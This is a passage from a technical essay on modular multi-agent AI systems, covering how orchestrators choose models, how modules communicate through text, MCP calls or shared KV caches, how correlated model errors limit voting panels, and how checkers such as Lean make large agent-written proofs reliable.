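When the pool included smaller models, the coordinator often learned to avoid them. TRINITY learned to use only the three commercial models on LiveCodeBench, and the Conductor learned to use the same three for most of its work. These are probably the largest models in the pool, though their developers don't publish model sizes. ToolOrchestra did include models specialised in maths and code, but its main results don't separate their contribution from GPT-5's.

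This makes the systems weak evidence for the strong version of the hypothesis. Training Fugu-Ultra's workers took the compute budgets of at least three frontier models, and nobody has compared Fugu-Ultra with a single model trained on the combined budget. The results are better evidence of adaptability. After extra training on randomly chosen pools of models, the Conductor scored almost 10% higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in a restricted test while using only open models. The extra training did not reduce its accuracy when it had only the commercial models.

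According to Sakana AI's *Models*, customers can remove models from plain Fugu's pool to meet privacy rules, so a hospital could exclude models from any company not approved to handle patient data. Fugu Ultra and Fugu Max have fixed pools, so a hospital that wanted a different pool would have to arrange it with Sakana.

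## How modules pass information to one another

Fugu-Ultra, the Conductor and ToolOrchestra all send text to the models they coordinate. Modules can also exchange structured data or vectors.

Whatever its form, an interface has to carry enough information for the receiving module to do its job, and a message has to mean the same thing on both sides. The interface should also keep working when someone upgrades one of the modules, and staff should be able to check what passed through it when an answer turns out to be wrong.

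A module's message can be accurate and still leave out information another module needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents that have to work out whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which type was ordered, the other knows which type was delivered, and there are two equally likely types. If each agent reports only the probability of a match, both report 50% whichever type they see. Both estimates are correct, but combining them doesn't help the agents determine whether the connector was right. If they exchange the types instead, they can tell whether the delivery matches the order.

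In a larger version with several requirements per order, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Chu and Shen measure what a format loses as

loss = *H*(*Y* given the reports) − *H*(*Y* given all the evidence)

where *Y* is the right answer and *H* is the uncertainty about it that remains, measured here in bits. For the connectors, the loss is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is everything there was to learn. On nine variants of a task with noisy sensors, this formula predicted how much worse the reports would do to within 0.03 bits.

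### Natural language

Every language model can read and write text, so an image reader from one company can work with an orchestrator from another without prior arrangement. People can read the messages too, and a newer model can usually replace an older one without changes to the rest of the system.

The drawbacks come from converting vectors into words and back. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of alternatives to text, calls this the "language bottleneck". The sending model writes its message one token at a time, and the receiving model then turns those tokens back into vectors. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed the process with two small models. An exchange took 1.6 seconds on average, and the sender spent 1.3 seconds of that writing an 80-token message.

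Text can also be ambiguous. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a coding model sends a writing model instructions for where to insert a passage. The instructions do not make clear that a certain marker separates paragraphs, so the writing model puts the passage in the wrong place. In a hospital, the meaning of an image reader's report of "no significant change" depends on whether last month's X-ray was clear or showed pneumonia.

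A message from another model can lower the receiving model's score. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 38.4% by itself and 32.1% after reading an analysis by Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar ability. When the two swapped roles, Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 35.5% to 41.0%.

### Structured calls

Structured formats remove some of the ambiguity. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a standard way to connect language models to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled," meaning the language model decides when to call them. The second hospital's orchestrator calls the drug checker as follows.

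1. The software that runs the orchestrator asks the drug checker's server for a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in plain language, and a *schema*, which lists the fields that a message must contain and the type of data in each.
2. The orchestrator picks the interaction checker and fills in the fields, for example `{"drug": "levofloxacin", "kidney": 150}`.
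3. The software sends this as a request, with the protocol version and the tool's name in the header. The server rejects the request if the header and the body disagree.
4. The checker runs and returns its result as text, as structured data, or as both.
5. The software passes the result to the orchestrator.

A tool can also have a schema for its output. If it does, Model Context Protocol (2025) requires the server to return data that fits the schema and recommends that the software receiving the data check it.

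A schema fixes the form of a message but not its meaning. For example, healthy kidneys remove a waste product called creatinine from the blood. A creatinine *level* of 150 micromoles per litre is a sign of poor kidney function, while a creatinine *clearance* of 150 millilitres per minute is a sign of very good function. If the records system sends the level but the drug checker is built to read the clearance, 150 passes every check and a patient with poor kidney function gets a full dose.

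Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output* documentation includes a harmless example of the same gap, in which a tool returns the temperatures of several cities. The schema requires each temperature to be a number, but the unit, degrees Celsius, appears only in the description. Software can therefore reject the word "warm" but not a temperature in Fahrenheit. Designers can reduce the risk by making the unit a separate required field, though a program can still fill it in wrongly.

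Many tools do not use the structured format. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of 22 popular MCP servers, found that 18 returned only text. Eight of these returned text that a program could parse, but the other ten turned the data into prose or a similar layout.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a whole task to another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the protocol in August 2026, it standardises four things: a card that describes what an agent can do and how to reach it, a task with an identity and a status, the messages about the task, and the finished product. A hospital's agent could send a week of scans to a radiology agent and check on the task later. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. That protects a company's secrets and makes agents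 easy to replace, but the hospital learns only what the radiology agent reports. The hospital also has to trust the card's description of the agent, because a digital signature can prove who issued the card but not that the agent reads scans well.

Standards also change. Before July 2026, an MCP client had to open a session and send every later request to the same copy of the server. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a new version that makes each request self-contained, so any copy can answer it. Developers had to adapt existing software, and even small revisions can cause problems. For example, the error code for a missing resource changed from −32002 to −32602, so a program that looks for the old code will no longer recognise the error. The project will now leave at least twelve months between announcing the end of a feature and removing it.

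### Sending vectors instead of words

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 words carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. Both figures are upper limits on useful information. Text is partly predictable, so a token usually carries less than its limit. A perplexity of 6.2, the estimate given above for a model with 500 billion parameters, corresponds to about 2.6 bits per token. Much of a vector may be noise, repetition, or detail that the receiving model cannot use, and nobody knows what share is usable.

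*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) puts the theoretical advantage of vectors at 377 times for a model with 8 billion parameters. That ratio results if each of a vector's 4,096 numbers can take only three distinguishable values, and it depends heavily on that assumption. The measured advantages are far smaller.

Most recent systems send a *KV cache*. The attention step in each layer of a language model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to take information from them. It stores these vectors in the cache to avoid recomputing them. Another model that receives the cache can in principle use what the first one computed without reading any text. But caches are large. A Qwen3-8B cache holds about 74,000 numbers per token, so a 1,000-token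 medical note takes up about 147 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes as text.

Two models arrange their vectors differently, so someone has to train a map between them. Suppose one model stores a patient's temperature in Celsius followed by the heart rate, and another stores the heart rate followed by the temperature in Fahrenheit. The map has to swap the two numbers and convert the temperature, which turns (39, 110) into (110, 102.2). Real models spread each concept over many numbers, so training has to find the map from examples.

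In Cache-to-Cache, the sending model is the *sharer* and the other is the *receiver*. Both read the same question and build their own caches. A small network, the fuser, then pairs up the layers of the two models, starting from the last, and calculates a correction for each layer:

new cache = receiver's cache + correction(receiver's cache, sharer's cache)

A switch in each layer determines whether the correction applies there. Fu and colleagues left both language models unchanged and trained only the fuser, on 500,000 general examples. The table shows averages over four multiple-choice tests with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. Qwen3-0.6B scored 37.0% alone.

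| Sharer | Sharer alone | Receiver with text | Receiver with cache | Time with text | Time with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.6% | 42.6% | 48.0% | 1.21 s | 0.35 s |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.4% | 42.4% | 46.6% | 0.72 s | 0.47 s |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2.6% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 5.69 s | 0.40 s |

Qwen3-4B-Base did so badly alone because it often ignored the instructions. Its cache was still useful to a model that could follow them.

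However, most of the improvement remained when Fu and colleagues used a copy of the receiver as the sharer. The average was then 46.4%, a gain of 9.5 points, compared with 11 points when the sharer was Qwen2.5-0.5B. Using a different model therefore added about 1.5 points.

Zou and colleagues avoid the need for a map between models by using copies of one model in different roles, such as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Normally a model turns its last vector into a token and feeds the token back in. In their system, LatentMAS, each agent instead feeds the vector itself back in for up to 80 steps, then passes its whole cache to the next agent. Only the last agent writes text. Compared with the same agents exchanging text, the system was about four times as fast, and average accuracy rose by 2.8% with the agents in a chain and 4.6% with a summariser over several experts. Individual results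 varied, and on one test of medical questions the 14-billion-parameter version scored 80.7% with caches and 80.3% with text.

### Testing whether the message matters

A receiver may score better after getting a message without using the message's content. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this by giving the last agent in LatentMAS a cache from a different question. On grade-school maths problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 93.68% with both the right cache and the wrong one. On medical questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to benefit from having a well-formed cache, almost regardless of which question it came from.

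The receiver could answer those questions alone, so it hardly needed a message. Cheng and colleagues therefore designed a task in which only the sender sees the relevant facts, and tested LatentMAS and two other systems on it. The sender reads four pairs of made-up names and words, and the receiver has to say which name goes with a given word.

| System | What it sends | Correct with the facts | Correct without the facts |
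|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | Whole cache, to a copy of the same model | 100% | 24% |
| KVComm | Cache from 11 of 36 layers, to a copy of the same model | 32% | 24% |
| Cache-to-Cache | Translated cache, from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 23% | 21% |

With the facts directly in its prompt, the receiver got nearly every answer right in all three setups. So a whole cache can carry private facts perfectly between copies of one model, while the translated cache carried no detectable trace of them. The test is somewhat unfair to Cache-to-Cache, which assumes that both models read the same input. But a hospital's modules need to share private facts, because only the image reader sees the X-ray.

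In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) also audited LatentMAS, with more mixed results. On harder maths problems, messages raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15 points. About 8.3 points of that gain remained when the message came from another problem, and the other 6.7 depended on the message's content. With Qwen3-8B, most of the gain did not depend on the content.

Newer systems are designed for receivers that have not seen the sender's material. In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine pairings of models on five datasets. Their method performed better than text communication on four datasets and was 6.8 times as fast. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that translated caches performed better than text for six pairings of Qwen3 models when both models read the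 same input, and that caches can also carry information from a Mistral model to a Qwen model.

Vector messages can have only a small advantage over text when the models come from different families. In *J-Comm* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B answered an average of 75 out of 198 graduate-level science questions correctly when it received vector messages from Qwen3-8B, and 73 when it received text. It still answered 69 correctly when the researchers shuffled part of the vector message. Without any message it answered 40 correctly, fewer than one would expect from guessing among four options, so some of the benefit may not come from the messages' scientific content.

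*XBridge* (2026) identifies a more worrying failure, in which translated vectors tend to preserve the general context but lose names, numbers and rare words. A drug checker might then receive the fact that a diabetic patient is taking something for an infection, but not the drug or the dose. XBridge sends such items as discrete symbols alongside the vectors, and its delay is still 11 times shorter than that of sending text.

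### What people can still read

Staff who investigate a bad answer can read a text message or a log of MCP calls, but not a cache. Richer channels are harder for people to check. Cheng and colleagues list the missing transcript among the drawbacks of LatentMAS, along with the need for compatible models. Zou and colleagues provide a "debug mode" that turns the vectors back into text. This may help staff find gross errors, but if a vector holds more than words can express, the translation has to leave something out.

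Drexler's essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* forecasts that vectors will replace text between models. It also argues that orchestrated systems are more legible because they consist of specialised parts with defined interfaces. Engineers could still see which module sent a message to which, and measure what each one does. But if the message is a cache, they lose the easiest way to find out why a module received bad information. A mixed interface like XBridge's is a reasonable compromise for a hospital, since staff could read the drug and the dose even if they could not read the rest.

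Many systems cannot yet pass internal states between modules. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) points out that developers often cannot access the internal states of commercial models. It suggests converting the model's written output into a vector instead, but that vector can hold no more information than the text.

### Shared abstractions

Translation between models would be easier if they all represented the world in much the same way. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that more capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even when they differ in design, training data or type of input (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026). According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence for convergence is overwhelming, but researchers do not agree on what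 the models are converging towards.

How much models converge depends on how their similarity is measured. One measure checks whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in two models, such as whether aspirin is closest to ibuprofen and paracetamol in both. Another compares the overall pattern of distances among all the items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that bigger models get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to see how much similarity arises by chance. After the correction, the overall pattern of distances largely stopped becoming more similar as models grew, but the similarity in nearest neighbours remained. This is not settled, because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the trend when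 researchers apply it to the highest score across a model's layers.

Shared neighbours are helpful for translation but do not guarantee a shared meaning, such as the same cutoff for "impaired kidney function."

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested convergence between embedding models in practice in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their system, vec2vec, translates text embeddings from one model to another without any examples of the same text embedded by both. Each model has one adapter that maps its embeddings into a common space and another that maps from that space back to the model's own. Training pushes the translated vectors to resemble the target model's embeddings, keep their distances from one another, and return to their starting point when translated back.

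Jha and colleagues trained the system on general questions and answers. To test it, they translated an embedding and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the target model came from the same text. Between the models GTR and E5, this worked 84% of the time on general text but only 1% of the time on patient records. The average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, hardly changed, at 0.83 and 0.82. Patient records probably resemble one another so much that a translation can land close to the right one and still be closer to many others. Translations between GTE and Stella matched perfectly on both kinds of text, but on general text the two models' embeddings already matched without translation.

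This kind of translation is also a security risk. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could protect privacy because the models exchange no text. But Jha and colleagues used translated embeddings to recover information about the original documents, such as the topic of an email, so a hospital should protect vectors as carefully as the records they come from.

In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) proposed designing a language for machines instead of relying on whatever their vectors happen to share. In this language, embeddings would replace words, and a graph of labelled links would replace syntax. One node could stand for the patient, another for the antibiotic, and a third for the shadow on the X-ray, with links showing how they are related. The third node could contain an embedding of the image itself, which would preserve detail that a written report might omit.

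Drexler argues that such a language is at least as expressive as human language, because an embedding can stand for any word and a graph can represent any sentence structure. This shows what the language could express, but the modules would still have to learn to use each embedding in the same way. Drexler also expects systems built on the language to be easier to interpret than today's large models. The graph's links might well be readable, but its embeddings would be no easier to interpret than other vectors.

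Some interpretability researchers think that similar languages already exist inside single networks. If parts of a network with different jobs have to work together, the messages between them need a consistent format. A third part that needs the same information can learn the existing format more easily than it can develop a new one. Decoding that format would then explain many messages at once, and changing a message in that format should have fewer side effects than changing parameters elsewhere. The objection is that training can connect any part of a network to any other if that reduces the loss. Long-lived software often has the same flaw, with functions that depend on hundreds of variables and have no clean boundaries, even though people wrote it and it works.

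### Problems that remain

A module should be able to pass on how sure it is. Its confidence is *calibrated* if, for instance, it is right in 80% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 80%. But even calibrated probabilities are tricky to combine. Suppose three modules read the same nurse's note, which makes the odds of pneumonia 4 to 1. Each also has one finding of its own, which multiplies the odds by 7/3. All three report odds of 9.3 to 1, or 90%. Averaging the probabilities gives 90%, which is too low because it ignores the agreement between three separate findings. Multiplying the odds gives 813 to 1, which is far too high because it counts the note three times. Dividing this by 4 twice removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds, 51 to 1, or 98%.

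In a similar task, Chu and Shen found that this correction recovered the exact answer for every pattern of evidence. It requires the orchestrator to know which evidence the modules share, and the separate findings must be independent given the true diagnosis. That independence may not hold for modules built from the same base model.

The meaning of a label can also change after an upgrade. Suppose a new version of the drug checker labels cases "moderate risk" that the old one labelled "high." Every message still fits the schema, but an orchestrator that stops prescriptions only at "high" now lets more of them through. MCP requests include the protocol version, but this does not show whether the meaning of the tool's labels has changed. To catch the change, the hospital would have to rerun old cases through the whole system and compare the final decisions with the earlier ones.

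When modules communicate through vectors, upgrading one can break the connection altogether. In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an interface between two small models and then replaced the sender. On maths problems, one receiver scored 12% with the original sender, 0.67% with the new one and 0.5% with no messages, so it kept only 1.5% of the benefit of communication. Another receiver kept 10%. On a test of choosing actions in a simulated household, neither kept any.

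The proposed remedy is to connect every model to a shared "bridge" model. With 20 models, direct links in both directions require 380 maps, while a bridge requires 40, one to the bridge and one from it for each model. Replacing a model then affects only its own two maps. The bridge restored some communication, but accuracy averaged only 14.8% on the maths problems and 27.3% on the household test. A faster version did about as well or better, although it builds the receiver's input from the task prompt instead of the sender's vectors, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depends on information from the sender.

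Summaries lose context because the sender has to guess what the receiver will need. Chu and Shen studied this with a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries. One agent had the manual, and another had the code of the entry it needed. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the second agent got 74 out of 100 answers right when the first sent as many entries as would fit, and all 100 right when the second sent its code first. In theory, sending all 64 entries takes 64 bits, while asking for one takes six bits for the question and one for the answer.

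Asking first is not always better. A compressed version of the whole manual fitted within the limit and worked equally well. When Chu and Shen tried a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, it left the code out of its question in 32 of 50 exchanges, so asking gave no advantage. A complete message is not always enough either. Even with the full text of a 1,024-entry manual, Qwen3.5-27B got three of 25 answers wrong until the experimenters let it reason for longer.

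A sensible design therefore sends a summary and keeps the original available. MCP supports this, since a server can return an identifier that the orchestrator passes back in a later call. The hospital's image reader could attach an identifier to each report, and the orchestrator could send it back to have the original image checked for a shadow in the lower left lung, but only if something prompted that check.

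Finally, developers have to test a module before some of its future partners exist. A new MCP feature needs a shared test before it can join the standard, so developers can check that their software handles messages in the right form. Training with varied partners also helps. The Conductor was trained with randomly chosen pools of models and then worked well with open models alone. Neither method ensures that future partners will mean the same thing by a message. The maker of the drug checker can test that it accepts every valid request, but not whether a future orchestrator will send the creatinine level or the creatinine clearance.

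## How errors spread and how they are caught

Luthra argues that modular systems are robust because when one module fails, the others keep working. This argument applies when the rest of the system can do without the broken module. In the second hospital, the modules depend on one another, so if the records system sends the wrong creatinine figure, the checker's result and the answer to the doctor can be wrong too.

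### Chains, checks and votes

Suppose a task has twenty stages, each stage succeeds 98% of the time, and a single error spoils the result. If errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If a check after every stage catches four in five errors and reruns the stage when it finds one, the chance of an error getting through a stage falls from 2% to about 0.4%, and the task succeeds 92% of the time. An equally good check only at the end, with one rerun if it finds an error, would raise the success rate to only about 85%, and the rerun would repeat all twenty stages. Simon's watchmaker Hora benefited from small assemblies in the same way.

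The same arithmetic applies to a single large model that works through twenty steps. A modular system's advantage is that its interfaces are convenient places to put checks, but whether this makes it more robust depends on how good those checks are and whether anyone adds them.

Another way to catch errors is to give several systems the same job, as Minsky proposed. If three systems each answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If the three always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one system, but uses three times as much computation.

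### Models that make the same mistakes

Different language models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would probably agree more often than chance. But the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the models a hospital would most want on a panel may be the least independent.

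Different models' forecasting errors are also closely correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among people in a crowd is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

Correlation limits how much each extra voter adds. If *n* voters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, then

effective number of independent votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

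*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models used as judges. At that correlation, the nine are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The best single judge beat the panel on two of three datasets and trailed it by only 0.2 points on the third.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when voters' errors are correlated, adding more voters cannot remove all of the error. For example, suppose each voter is right 80% of the time and half the variation behind their errors is common to all of them. By the proof's formula, an unlimited number of such voters would together still be wrong about 12% of the time, more often than three independent voters of the same accuracy.

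A panel of models can be more or less accurate than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimated that 21 combinations of models and prompts gave only 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A plain majority also gives the weakest model as much weight as the strongest, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

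Discussion among the judges doesn't reliably help either. In *SLMJury* (2026), no group of small models that debated did better than its strongest member alone, probably because a judge with the right verdict can switch after seeing a confident wrong one.

An obvious remedy is to buy the second opinion from a different company. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a good reason to do so: in a group of 17 models answering questions about images, the shared errors of models from one family could outvote the best model when it was right. But the benefit of mixing families can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

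rate at which both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

One test read the models' judgements from their internal vectors. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, versus 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower, at 8.9% versus 9.8%. With another way of reading the vectors, this rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs.

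This follows from the formula. Suppose a hospital has two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%. In this example, the hospital would gain more from two more accurate checkers than from two less similar ones.

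Staff can find some shared errors without an answer key by checking for contradictions. If two models both classify "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, both must be wrong about one of the claims. But if both models classify only the second claim as true, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

Correlations between pairs of models also don't fully determine how well a larger group can do. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each model gets two wrong. In one group, all three models fail on the first question, and a different model fails on each of the others. In another group, no model fails on the first question, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both groups, every pair of models fails together on exactly one question, so the correlations are identical. But a perfect router would get three questions right with the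 first group and all four with the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of 330 maths problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No router, vote or cascade that picks one of these models' answers could therefore score above 94.8% on this set. The 5.2% figure comes from only 17 problems, and a few of those may have had mistakes in the answer key.

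Choosing models that differ from one another can still reduce errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, and more right answers on nine. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer right ones, and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. A hospital might prefer more unanswered questions to more wrong answers, because it can send an unanswered question to a pharmacist.

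### What coordination does to errors

Most of these studies test single answers. Agents act over many steps, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways to organise such work:

- a single agent
- independent agents, whose outputs the system simply joins together
- agents under a central coordinator
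- agents that debate as equals
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct exchanges between agents

They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations total. Every system had the same tools and instructions. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change from that rate for two of the other designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
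|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The largest gain was 80.8%, from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks. The largest loss was 70.0%, from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and multi-agent designs was −0.3%.

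The extremes depend on how well the task divides. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations. Making an object in Minecraft means looking up a recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object, in that order. The coordinator still assigned recipe research, inventory checks and crafting to separate agents. Only the crafting job was necessary, and the messages used up much of the budget.

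Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This pattern held for 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations on software repair and command-line tasks. But debating agents gained 5.6% on office tasks, where the single agent was already well above the threshold.

The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but it depends on the result that extra agents help less on tasks where a single agent already does well. They treat that result as unconfirmed under their stricter test, which accounts for there being only six benchmarks. The result that passes this test is that systems do better on tasks where a single agent already does well.

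Coordination also took many more turns. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task. Independent agents needed 58% more, debating agents 263% more, agents under a coordinator 285% more, and the hybrid 515% more.

According to the paper, every system had the same average budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt, which is hard to reconcile with the reported efficiency figures. Agents under a coordinator succeeded about as often as a single agent (46.3% versus 46.6%) but had only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used three times as many tokens. Perhaps the systems had equal limits but used different amounts, in which case the comparison favours the multi-agent systems.

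### What the amplification figures mean

*Error amplification* is the factor by which errors grow in a multi-agent system relative to a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues report factors of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating agents, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each run's record. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because the single agent failed on 53% of tasks and no system could fail 17 times as often. Measured in failed tasks, amplification was about 1.1 to 1.3.

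The ranking of the designs is plausible because a coordinator can compare the agents' work before using it, while the independent design joins outputs without comparing them. Independent agents that voted might have done better. Amplification did not predict success once the analysis controlled for other factors. Its coefficient was 0.014, and chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about two-thirds of the time.

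The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (cross-validated *R*² = 0.373). A much simpler model, which used only the underlying model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added little. The full model was more useful for choosing between designs, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations.

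The study's main limitation as a test of the modularity hypothesis is that most teams consisted of copies of one general model in different roles. It therefore measures the harm from dividing work, with little chance of a benefit from specialist skill. In a small trial of 13 mixed teams on web research, those with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while those that debated scored 2 points higher. But these teams also combined general models, so a team with a properly trained drug checker might do better.

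### Where failures begin

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure. As Kim, Gu and colleagues summarise them, the failures fall into three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification.

All three could occur in the second hospital. The specification would fail if the instruction to check an antibiotic didn't say to consider the patient's other drugs. The agents would be misaligned if the image reader reported on last month's X-ray while the orchestrator expected today's. Verification would fail if the orchestrator accepted the checker's all-clear without confirming that the checker had received a kidney result. A better drug checker would not prevent any of these errors.

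Kim, Gu and colleagues built on this taxonomy to count errors in their own runs. At baseline, 16–25% involved omitting earlier information. A central coordinator reduced this to 8.3%, while the rate stayed at 24.1% with independent agents. Coordinators also reduced contradictions from 12–19% to 9.1%.

However, communication caused new failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. Their rate was 1.8% under a coordinator, 3.2% in debates and 12.4% in the hybrid, the most complicated arrangement. Numerical errors also became more common in the hybrid because agents passed on rounded figures. So a coordinator can help agents keep track of what they know, but adding more channels between them can undo some of the benefit.

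### Proof checkers

Checks work best when they are strict and make different mistakes from the agents whose work they examine. Mathematics has such checks. For example, Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

In 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the review a mathematician found a gap that took a year to repair. For the computer-checked version, dozens of agents running a general-purpose Claude model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

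The final proof depends on 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had a 99.99% chance of being right and nothing checked them, the chance that all were right would be about 5%. With Lean, the proof is incomplete until every theorem passes, so failed attempts don't weaken the result, however many the agents make.

The checker alone was not enough, because in early attempts the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the platform, says this lets people and agents work on different parts at the same time.

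Each statement in the graph works as an interface. An agent can use a theorem from its statement alone, even while another agent is still looking for the proof. If someone replaces that proof with a shorter one, nothing else has to change. The statement also has an exact meaning that Lean enforces, unlike a drug checker's label of "moderate risk."

Copies of one model probably have many of the same blind spots, but this matters much less when Lean checks their proofs. Lean applies fixed logical rules, so it rejects a proof with a missing step even if every copy finds the argument convincing.

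Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what people meant, so a valid proof could prove the wrong theorem. Anthropic therefore used another program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* also reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps.

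Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a still larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

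Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a problem in a published argument for an important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Human reviewers had missed the problem, but Lean's strict checker caught it. The team proved the theorem a different way.

These projects are strong evidence that many fallible agents can produce a reliable result when a dependable checker must approve their work. They are weaker evidence about specialist models, because the agents in the Fermat project shared one general model and the specialist part was Lean, an ordinary program. Hospitals have no comparable checker for most decisions. No program can prove that the patient has pneumonia, for example, though software can check that a dose is below a listed maximum.

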